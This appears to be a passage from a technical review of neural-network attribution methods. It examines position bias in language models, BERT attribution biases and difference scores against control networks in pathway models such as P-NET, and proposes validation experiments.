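If a trained model gives the first document extra attention even when every document is a dummy, the cause could be the causal mask or a preference learned from pretraining text, such as news articles that put the main facts first. Content-free input can't distinguish these explanations, because it passes through the same trained weights in both cases. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the pretraining text, the architecture or the optimisation.

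Training the same architecture on different data can help separate the effects of architecture and data. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained GPT-2 and Llama networks from scratch on lists of 64 items. Networks trained to recall the whole list tended to start from its beginning, while those trained to recall only the last few items did best on the most recent ones. When GPT-2 networks learned both tasks together, their recall of the whole list became U-shaped across positions. The larger Llama network still recalled nearly everything when trained on both tasks, but it started from either end of the list.

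The reverse comparison keeps the data and changes the architecture. On the whole-list task, a recurrent network, which processes one item at a time, also favoured the beginning. T5, a transformer whose encoder has no causal mask, recalled all positions about equally well. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the preference for the beginning requires both the task and one-directional processing. T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways, so the mask may not be the only reason their results differ.

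Wu and colleagues systematically varied the architecture and training data of small attention networks. Each network saw eight labelled items and had to find the label of the one that matched a query. Networks with a causal mask favoured early positions even when the match was equally likely to be at any position during training, and adding layers strengthened this preference. When the match was always first or last during training, networks with a position encoding learned to favour both ends over the middle, while networks with only the causal mask learned to favour the first position but not the last. The architecture therefore affects which position preferences a network can learn from its data, so the effects of architecture and data don't simply add up.

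Chowdhury compares Qwen2 before and after pretraining. The ratio of influence between the most and least influential positions was about 100 in the untrained network and about 1,000 in the trained one. He concludes that ordinary training doesn't overcome the architecture's U-shape. But the ratio grew about tenfold during training, and this comparison can't show whether the training text caused the increase or whether the architecture would have produced it on any text. Measurements of an untrained network can't detect bias that arises during training, as the two-node example showed.

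A better test would be to pretrain the same architecture on text in which the important facts are spread evenly across positions. Any remaining preference for certain positions could not come from where the facts appeared in the training text. For a large model, this would require the expensive retraining that content-free inputs were meant to avoid.

### Preferences for words and positions in attribution methods

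Fine-tuning, which continues the training of a pretrained model on a small dataset, takes much less computation. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) used it to study attribution methods on data with nothing to learn. The artificial inputs were sequences of 20 tokens, such as random commas and full stops, with random labels. The researchers fine-tuned BERT and its successor ModernBERT, two models that read text in both directions, with ten random seeds each. As expected, accuracy stayed at chance. They then used each of six attribution methods to identify the most important token in each input.

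If nothing favoured any position, each of the 20 would be picked equally often. The study compares the actual distributions using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. It defines three measures:

- **Bias-cons** is the average distance between the distributions from two seeds, for one model and one attribution method.
- **Bias-agg** is the distance between the distribution pooled over all ten seeds and a uniform one.
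- **Bias-attr** is the average distance between one method's pooled distribution and those of the other five methods.

Bias-agg and Bias-cons can differ sharply. If each of the ten networks always picked its own two positions, so that the preference varied purely by seed, the pooled distribution would be uniform and Bias-agg would be 0, but Bias-cons would be 1. A high Bias-agg with a low Bias-cons indicates a preference that persists across seeds.

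Bias-agg combines bias from the model with bias from the attribution method. Kamp and colleagues separate the two by comparing six methods on the same model. If the model were the only source of bias, all six would show the same bias, so they attribute any differences to the methods. For position, the plain gradient had the highest Bias-attr in five of six combinations of model and dataset. On commas and full stops, its Bias-agg for position was 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT, compared with 0.11 and 0.16 for integrated gradients.

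This separation is incomplete. Bias-attr measures how much a method disagrees with the others, so if five methods shared a flaw, the sixth would appear the most biased. Even a preference that all six methods share may not come from the model. Kamp and colleagues found that the method with the highest Bias-attr for position was also the furthest from uniform in all six combinations. That supports their suspicion of outliers, but a model trained on random labels can still be more sensitive to some positions than others, and the plain gradient may correctly reflect this.

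ModernBERT had lower average position bias than BERT on two datasets and tied on the third, while BERT had lower word bias on all three. The two models differ in architecture, size and pretraining text, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the differences in bias.

A second experiment used real text, in which position and content are hard to separate. The models had to recognise statements about causes, and each input joined three sentences with the same label. To isolate the effect of position while keeping the content, the researchers used all six orders of each trio, so every sentence appeared equally often in each position. BERT's scores slightly favoured the last sentence, especially when none of the three described a cause.

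### Known relevant words and retrained layers of BERT

Retraining only part of a pretrained model shows what the inherited weights contribute to its importance scores. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Dox and colleagues (2026) took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia plot summaries and wrote female, male and non-binary versions of each. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". The model has to identify which version it is given. Since only the gendered words differ, the researchers know which words are relevant. Their measure, mass accuracy, is the share of total importance that falls on those words.

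They trained different parts of BERT and kept the rest at its pretrained values. The embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first attention layer.

| Network | Embeddings | Attention layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, output layer only | inherited | inherited | 98.7% |
| BERT, new embeddings | trained from scratch | inherited | 99.8% |
| BERT, adjusted embeddings | fine-tuned | inherited | 99.8% |
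| BERT, adjusted throughout | fine-tuned | fine-tuned | 99.7% |
| Small network with one attention layer | trained from scratch | trained from scratch | 99.5% |

All five networks were almost equally accurate, but their importance scores differed. Among the BERT networks, the two in which training changed only the embeddings and the output layer put the most importance on the gendered words. Wilming and colleagues conclude that gender bias in the inherited embeddings shifts importance towards other words. The BERT networks share one architecture, so it can't explain the differences between them.

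The small network did even better, but it has a different architecture from BERT and no pretraining. The proper comparison would be BERT trained from scratch on the same sentences.

The result for the fully fine-tuned network is harder to explain. Its embeddings were fine-tuned too, yet the gendered words had lower importance scores than in the networks whose attention layers stayed fixed. If inherited bias were the only cause, more retraining should have helped. Another possibility is that when only the embeddings and the output layer can change, training has to encode the answer in the embeddings of the gendered words. That would raise those words' scores even if the inherited embeddings had no gender bias.

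## Subtracting control scores from real scores

A difference score is a node's importance score on the real data minus its score under a control. A positive value is supposed to mean that the node matters more than its position in the network explains. Fortelny and Bock introduced the calculation for their T cell network in 2020, and Esser-Skala and Fortelny adapted it to P-NET in 2023. It works like this:

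1. Train the same architecture many times on the real data and many times on the control data, with a new random seed each time.
2. Discard networks that predict poorly, if the control allows it.
3. Score every node in every network and take absolute values.
4. Quantile-normalise the scores, which gives every network the same set of values in a different order.
5. Average each node's scores within each condition and subtract the control average from the real one.
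6. Test each node's difference against the variation between seeds, and correct for the number of nodes tested.

The two studies differ in several of these steps.

| | Fortelny and Bock | Esser-Skala and Fortelny |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Artificial inputs, every gene predictive | Shuffled labels |
| Score | Perturbation score | DeepLIFT, after P-NET's degree adjustment |
| Accuracy filter | Test error below 0.2 | None |
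| Networks per condition | 42 | 51 |
| Test for each node | t-test, Benjamini–Hochberg correction | None |

A filter on accuracy would have removed every shuffled-label network, since none of them can predict the labels of new patients.

Quantile normalisation has the largest effect on what a difference score means. It ranks the nodes within each network by score, then replaces each node's score with the average of the scores at that rank across all the networks.

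| | Real | Control | Real, normalised | Control, normalised | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene 1 | 10 | 2 | 6.5 | 3 | +3.5 |
| Gene 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6.5 | −3.5 |
| Gene 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Gene 2 had a higher raw score on the real data than under the control, but its difference score is negative because it ranked first under the control and second on the real data. The normalised scores have the same total in every network, so the difference scores add up to zero. If any node has a positive difference score, at least one other must have a negative one, even if the real signal raised every raw score.

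### AR, MDM4 and TP53 in P-NET

Esser-Skala and Fortelny discuss the difference scores of three genes in P-NET's gene layer. The score for AR, the androgen receptor gene, was strongly positive, which makes sense because androgen signalling is central to prostate cancer. MDM4's score was also positive. TP53's was negative, and they conclude that network bias drives its importance, noting that TP53 has many functions and is known to bias computational analyses.

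When Elmarakeby and colleagues disabled MDM4 in four prostate cancer cell lines, the cells' viability fell by about 50 to 80%. But they had picked MDM4 because of its high raw score, so the result supports the uncorrected ranking as much as the corrected one. AR was also near the top of both rankings.

That leaves TP53 as the informative case, and outside evidence favours its raw score. Elmarakeby and colleagues list TP53 among the known drivers of prostate cancer that earlier work had linked to metastatic disease. The MDM4 result also supports TP53's importance, because MDM4 blocks the TP53 protein. A drug that inhibits MDM4 worked better on cells with intact TP53 than on cells with mutated TP53.

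TP53 gets a negative score after quantile normalisation because it ranks fifth on the real labels but typically ranks second under shuffled labels. The score suggests that TP53 is less specific to this comparison than AR, but TP53 may still be important, since fifth out of 9,229 genes is a very high rank.

### Lower correlations between four cancers

Esser-Skala and Fortelny tested whether the correction makes scores more specific by training P-NET to predict metastasis in four cancers, using another dataset with 1,668 lung, 1,337 breast, 1,007 colorectal and 717 prostate samples and data on about 410 genes. Correlations between the node scores of different cancers were 0.55 to 0.83 for the raw scores and −0.02 to 0.47 for the difference scores. They conclude that the correction removes bias and makes the scores more specific to each cancer.

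However, lower correlation doesn't mean better accuracy. Random numbers would have looked perfectly specific because their correlations would have been near zero. And if one gene promotes metastasis in all four cancers, an accurate method should give it a high score in each.

Subtracting noise also lowers correlations. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the real scores for two cancers and $C_1$ and $C_2$ their control scores. Then

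$$\operatorname{cov}(R_1 - C_1,\, R_2 - C_2) = \operatorname{cov}(R_1, R_2) + \operatorname{cov}(C_1, C_2) - \operatorname{cov}(R_1, C_2) - \operatorname{cov}(C_1, R_2) .$$

If the control scores were pure noise, unrelated to each other and to the real scores, only the first term on the right would remain. Quantile normalisation gives the control scores about the same variance as the real ones, so each difference would have twice the variance of a real score, and every correlation would halve. The range of 0.55 to 0.83 would fall to 0.28 to 0.42, even though the subtraction had removed no bias.

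But noise can't explain the lowest value. Every pair of cancers had a correlation of at least 0.55 before subtraction, so the correlation can fall near zero only if the last two terms are large. One cancer's control scores must therefore resemble another cancer's real scores, which means the control captured something the cancers share. That could be the wiring, or it could be the mutation frequencies, since a gene that is often mutated in several cancers can score high in all of them whatever the labels are.

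A simple check would be to subtract each control score from the real score of a different node, chosen at random from the same layer. This adds the same amount of noise but removes no bias, so any further drop under the proper subtraction would have to come from node-specific information in the control scores. Checking accuracy requires outside evidence, such as whether genes known to drive only one of the cancers move up in that cancer and down in the others.

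### What the subtraction assumes

Treating a difference score as the importance that remains once architectural bias is gone requires five premises:

1. The effects of data and wiring on a score add up.
2. Scores from the two conditions are on the same scale.
3. The real and control networks train in a comparable way.
4. The control contains none of the signal the researcher is looking for.
5. Another reasonable control would give much the same answer.

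The two-node network shows how additivity can fail. Its control scores are 5.9% for node A, which has two inputs, and 94.1% for node B, which has eight. Suppose that in the real data, both of A's inputs carry the signal $s$, but only two of B's do and the other six are zero. Both nodes then have an activation of $2s$, and training gives them equal outgoing weights. Each supplies 50% of the output, but their difference scores are +44 points for A and −44 for B.

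The raw scores were right in this case. Each node had two informative inputs and supplied half of the output, so there was no bias to remove. B's six silent connections gave it no advantage, but the subtraction still penalises B for them. In the table, B's number of informative inputs varies, while both of A's inputs remain informative.

| B's informative inputs | B's share of all informative inputs | B's share of the output | Difference score | Ratio to control |
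|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 20% | −74 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | −44 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 67% | 80% | −14 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 80% | 94.1% | 0 | 1.00 |

B never gets a positive score here, even when it supplies 80% of the output. A negative difference score means that a node contributes less than the wiring predicts for equally informative inputs, but the node may still be important.

The score is reasonable to use for finding pathways that are unusually informative for their size, which a biologist may want to do. The result in the second row fits that purpose, because all of A's inputs are informative and only a quarter of B's are. Fortelny and Bock count a similar pattern in their simulation as a success. But the score can't then also be used as an estimate of how much the node contributes to the prediction.

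### Scale and training conditions

Quantile normalisation forces the real and control scores onto the same scale. This removes the contrast between a disease that depends on a few genes and a control in which all genes are equally informative, even though that contrast is part of what the network learned. The problem is smaller with control scores from shuffled labels, which were already on a similar scale to the real scores.

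Taking absolute values also distorts the subtraction. If a node's signed control score varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, its absolute values average about 0.16, and training more networks doesn't reduce that average. More is therefore subtracted from a node with erratic control scores than from one with stable scores. The real scores are inflated in the same way, but the inflation cancels only if the node's scores are equally erratic in both conditions.

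Part of the difference score can also come from training length, if the control networks stop training earlier or later than the real ones. Hartman, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting biologically informed neural networks for enhanced proteomic biomarker discovery*, trained visible networks on blood plasma proteins. Longer training improved accuracy but made the networks depend on combinations of scarce proteins such as antibodies. Fortelny and Bock's accuracy filter helps by keeping only networks that have learned their task, whether real or artificial.

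Such a filter cannot work with shuffled labels. Esser-Skala and Fortelny instead present their two controls as showing the bias at opposite extremes of accuracy, one near-perfect and one at chance. The real P-NET performs between these extremes, with an AUC of 0.93 in the original paper, but its bias does not necessarily lie between those of the two controls.

A control task as difficult as the real one would be better, but it is hard to build. If all 9,229 genes were equally informative and had independent noise, each gene would need an AUC of only about 0.506 for the best combination to reach 0.93. A network could hardly learn such faint signals from the roughly 800 patients in the training set. If genes shared noise, each gene could have a stronger signal, but the researcher would have to decide which genes share it, and that choice would affect the control scores.

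### Signal that remains in the control

Subtracting control scores obtained with shuffled labels may remove too much from the scores of genes like TP53, because a high mutation frequency can still raise a gene's control score. A driver gene may be mutated often because its mutations help tumours grow, in which case the subtraction removes some of the biological signal along with the bias.

The wiring can also contain real signal, because some hubs do regulate many processes. A correction for connectivity penalises these hubs along with those that are merely well studied. This penalty is acceptable if the difference score is meant to show what the dataset adds to existing knowledge, so that even a well-known regulator needs support from the new data to score highly, and if nobody treats a low score as evidence against that existing knowledge.

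The choice of control probably affects the results a great deal. In P-NET, the real scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the shuffled-label scores and 0.25 with the scores from deterministic inputs. If all three sets have the same spread, the two sets of difference scores have a correlation of about 0.62 when the controls have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and about 0.22 when the controls are uncorrelated.

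TP53's score may even change sign depending on the control. TP53 is one of P-NET's top genes, so its score would probably have been positive with deterministic inputs as the control, at least before normalisation. Researchers could report the scores from both controls and put more trust in genes that are positive in each.

Another option is to compare two real datasets instead of using an artificial control. Fortelny and Bock did this in four of their five applications. In one, they trained the same network to recognise immune cell types in bone marrow and again in cord blood, then compared the node scores. STAT2 mattered more in bone marrow and STAT4 more in cord blood. Both conditions have realistic inputs and a learnable task, so the training is more comparable. But a node that is essential in both gets a difference near zero, and the result depends on which datasets the researcher compares.

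### Ratios and z-scores

If the effects of data and wiring multiply, the researcher should divide the real score by the control score, as with attention to a dummy document. A third option is a z-score, which divides the difference by the standard deviation of the control scores. The made-up nodes below show how much the choice can matter.

| | Real score | Control mean | Control standard deviation | Difference | Ratio | z-score |
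|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Medium pathway | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.4 | 8 |
| Small pathway | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 3.0 | 4 |

Each measure ranks a different node first. Ratios tend to rank nodes with tiny control scores highly, and for those nodes a small error in the control score changes the ratio a lot. In the two-node example, the ratios are 8.5 for A and 0.53 for B, even though the contributions are equal.

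Network scientists commonly use z-scores to compare networks of different density. *Functional connectivity networks for transportation delay analysis* (2026) gives an example with transitivity, which measures how often two neighbours of a node are themselves linked. Two ways of inferring the links gave nearly the same average transitivity, 0.554 and 0.594. But when compared with random networks that had the same numbers of nodes and links, their average z-scores were 2.03 and 0.01 respectively.

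The meaning of an importance score's z-score depends on what varied between the control networks. If only the random seeds varied, adding dropout could make the control scores more stable and raise a node's z-score even if its real and control averages stayed the same.

### P-values from replicate networks

Fortelny and Bock test each node with a t-test on its scores in the replicate networks, much as biologists test for differences in gene expression. But each replicate here is another training run on data from the same experiment, whereas in a gene expression study it is usually another patient or cell culture.

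With $n$ networks per condition, an average difference $d$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ in each condition, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{d}{\sigma \sqrt{2/n}} .$$

For $d = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, 42 networks per condition give $t = 2.3$ and a p-value of about 0.02. With 420 networks per condition, $t$ rises to 7.2 and the p-value falls to about $10^{-12}$. The extra networks require only computing time and add no evidence about T cells.

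The real and control data differ in many ways, so a node's average score is almost never exactly the same in both. With enough replicates, nearly every node would become significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction accounts for the number of nodes but can't prevent this. Fortelny and Bock reduced every group to 42 networks, the size of the smallest group, so the number of significant nodes depends partly on how many networks passed the accuracy filter.

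The test shows whether seed-to-seed variation could explain a difference. To find out whether the difference would hold for new patients, a researcher has to vary the patients. One way is to draw a new sample of patients from the dataset with replacement, train several networks in each of the two conditions, and repeat. With 100 samples and ten networks per condition, this takes 2,000 training runs. If each run takes ten minutes, they would take about two weeks on one computer.

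Cross-validation also changes which patients the network trains on, but only slightly. *CLinNET* (2026), a visible network that classifies patients by deletions and duplications in their genes, averages its importance scores over 20 folds. In an ordinary 20-fold split, any two training sets share about 95% of their samples.

### Dividing by connectivity

Some developers skip the control and divide each score by a function of the node's degree (its number of connections). P-NET divides by degree, but only for the few nodes whose degree is far above average. *CLinNET* divides every score by degree, which avoids the abrupt threshold.

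Hartman and colleagues divide each node's importance score by the logarithm of the number of nodes connected to it by paths in either direction. Of the connectivity measures they tried, this number and its logarithm correlated most strongly with the importance scores, although the strength varied between layers. They justify the logarithm by saying that the number of connections in a fully connected graph grows exponentially with the number of nodes, but it grows with the square, so the logarithm needs another justification. The correction is also weak, because the divisor for a node connected to 1,000 others is only three times the divisor for a node connected to ten.

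Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer both P-NET's rule and the logarithmic one in ProMetNet, the visible network they describe in *Biochemically Constrained Multi‐Omics Integration Reveals Protein–Metabolite Dependencies Across Diseases*. They used P-NET's rule for their analysis. Three years earlier, Esser-Skala and Fortelny had found that strong correlations with reachability remained after applying that rule.

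In the two-node example with equally informative inputs, B's contribution is 16 times A's. The table shows what remains of that ratio.

| Correction | B's score relative to A's |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| P-NET's rule (neither node is far enough above average) | 16 |
| Logarithm of connected nodes, counting the node itself | 9.6 |
| Degree, for every node | 5.3 |
| Control score | 1 |

Division by the control score works perfectly here only because the real and control data are identical.

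Formulas need no second round of training and add no noise from shuffled labels. But the bias depends on more than the connections. When every input carries independent noise, A and B have equal perturbation scores, and dividing by degree would make A look three times as important as B. No formula based only on the connections can be right for both this case and the noiseless one.

### Testing difference scores against a known answer

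Researchers rarely test importance scores. *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* (2026) reviewed 59 supervised studies, 22 of which used an explicit attribution or feature-importance method. Only one of the 59 tested whether its explanations were stable, robust or faithful to the model. The most useful test of difference scores would be one where the right answer is known in advance.

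Artificial data alone don't show which features a network uses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images in which an object in the centre and objects at the edge were all meant to determine the label. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. Anyone who assumed it also used the central object would have marked a correct importance map as wrong.

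They therefore set the weights by hand as well. Their main network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, and it finds the most common colour in an image by detecting each colour and counting its pixels. Every pixel in the coloured patches is relevant by design, and equally so. To compare importance scores $a_j$ with the known relevance $g_j$, they compute

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|},$$

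and combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. A method fails if its F1 score is below 0.5. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline and passed with the image's true background colour, which was only slightly lighter than black. An attribution method can thus fail for reasons unrelated to architectural bias, and a test of difference scores has to rule this out first.

For that purpose, researchers could set the weights of a small pathway network by hand and check whether the attribution method recovers each hidden node's known contribution. Zhang and colleagues tested only input features, and only on image networks. But hand-set weights can't test the subtraction itself, because much of the bias arises during training and the control requires training too. A second experiment would need trained networks and a planted signal:

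1. Keep P-NET's wiring and the real mutation data, but generate new labels from a few chosen pathways, with enough noise to match the accuracy of the real task.
2. Plant the signal in a hub, in a small pathway, in both, or in neither.
3. Train replicate networks on these labels and on the control, and compute raw scores, difference scores, ratios, z-scores and degree-corrected scores.
4. Erase the planted genes from the test data and measure the loss of accuracy, to confirm that the networks use them.
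5. Repeat everything with many new sets of labels.

Planting the signal in the hub tests the harder case, which Fortelny and Bock's 12-node simulation left out. With no planted signal, about 5% of nodes should have an uncorrected p-value below 0.05. If far more do, the t-test on replicates is too lenient.

The measure of success would need to change because the formulas above ignore signs. In the two-node example with equal contributions, the difference scores of +44 and −44 would get perfect precision and recall, even though the correction marks B as less important than expected. If negative scores counted as zero, recall would drop to 50%, but the F1 score of 0.67 would still pass. The raw scores would get 100% precision and recall.

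Overlapping pathways are a harder problem. If a planted gene belongs to ten pathways, a network can send the gene's signal through any of them, so there may be no single right answer for the pathway nodes. The test should start with pathways that share few genes, and it should score genes and pathways separately.

Simulations like this are already practical for input features. *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits* (2026) simulated traits that depended only on interacting, dominant or recessive genetic variants. One scenario had about as much noise as is estimated for schizophrenia, where common variants explain about a quarter of the variation in risk. With a strict threshold, the importance scores produced few false positives even when the signal was fairly weak, and the proposed p-values were reliable across the simulated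 scenarios.
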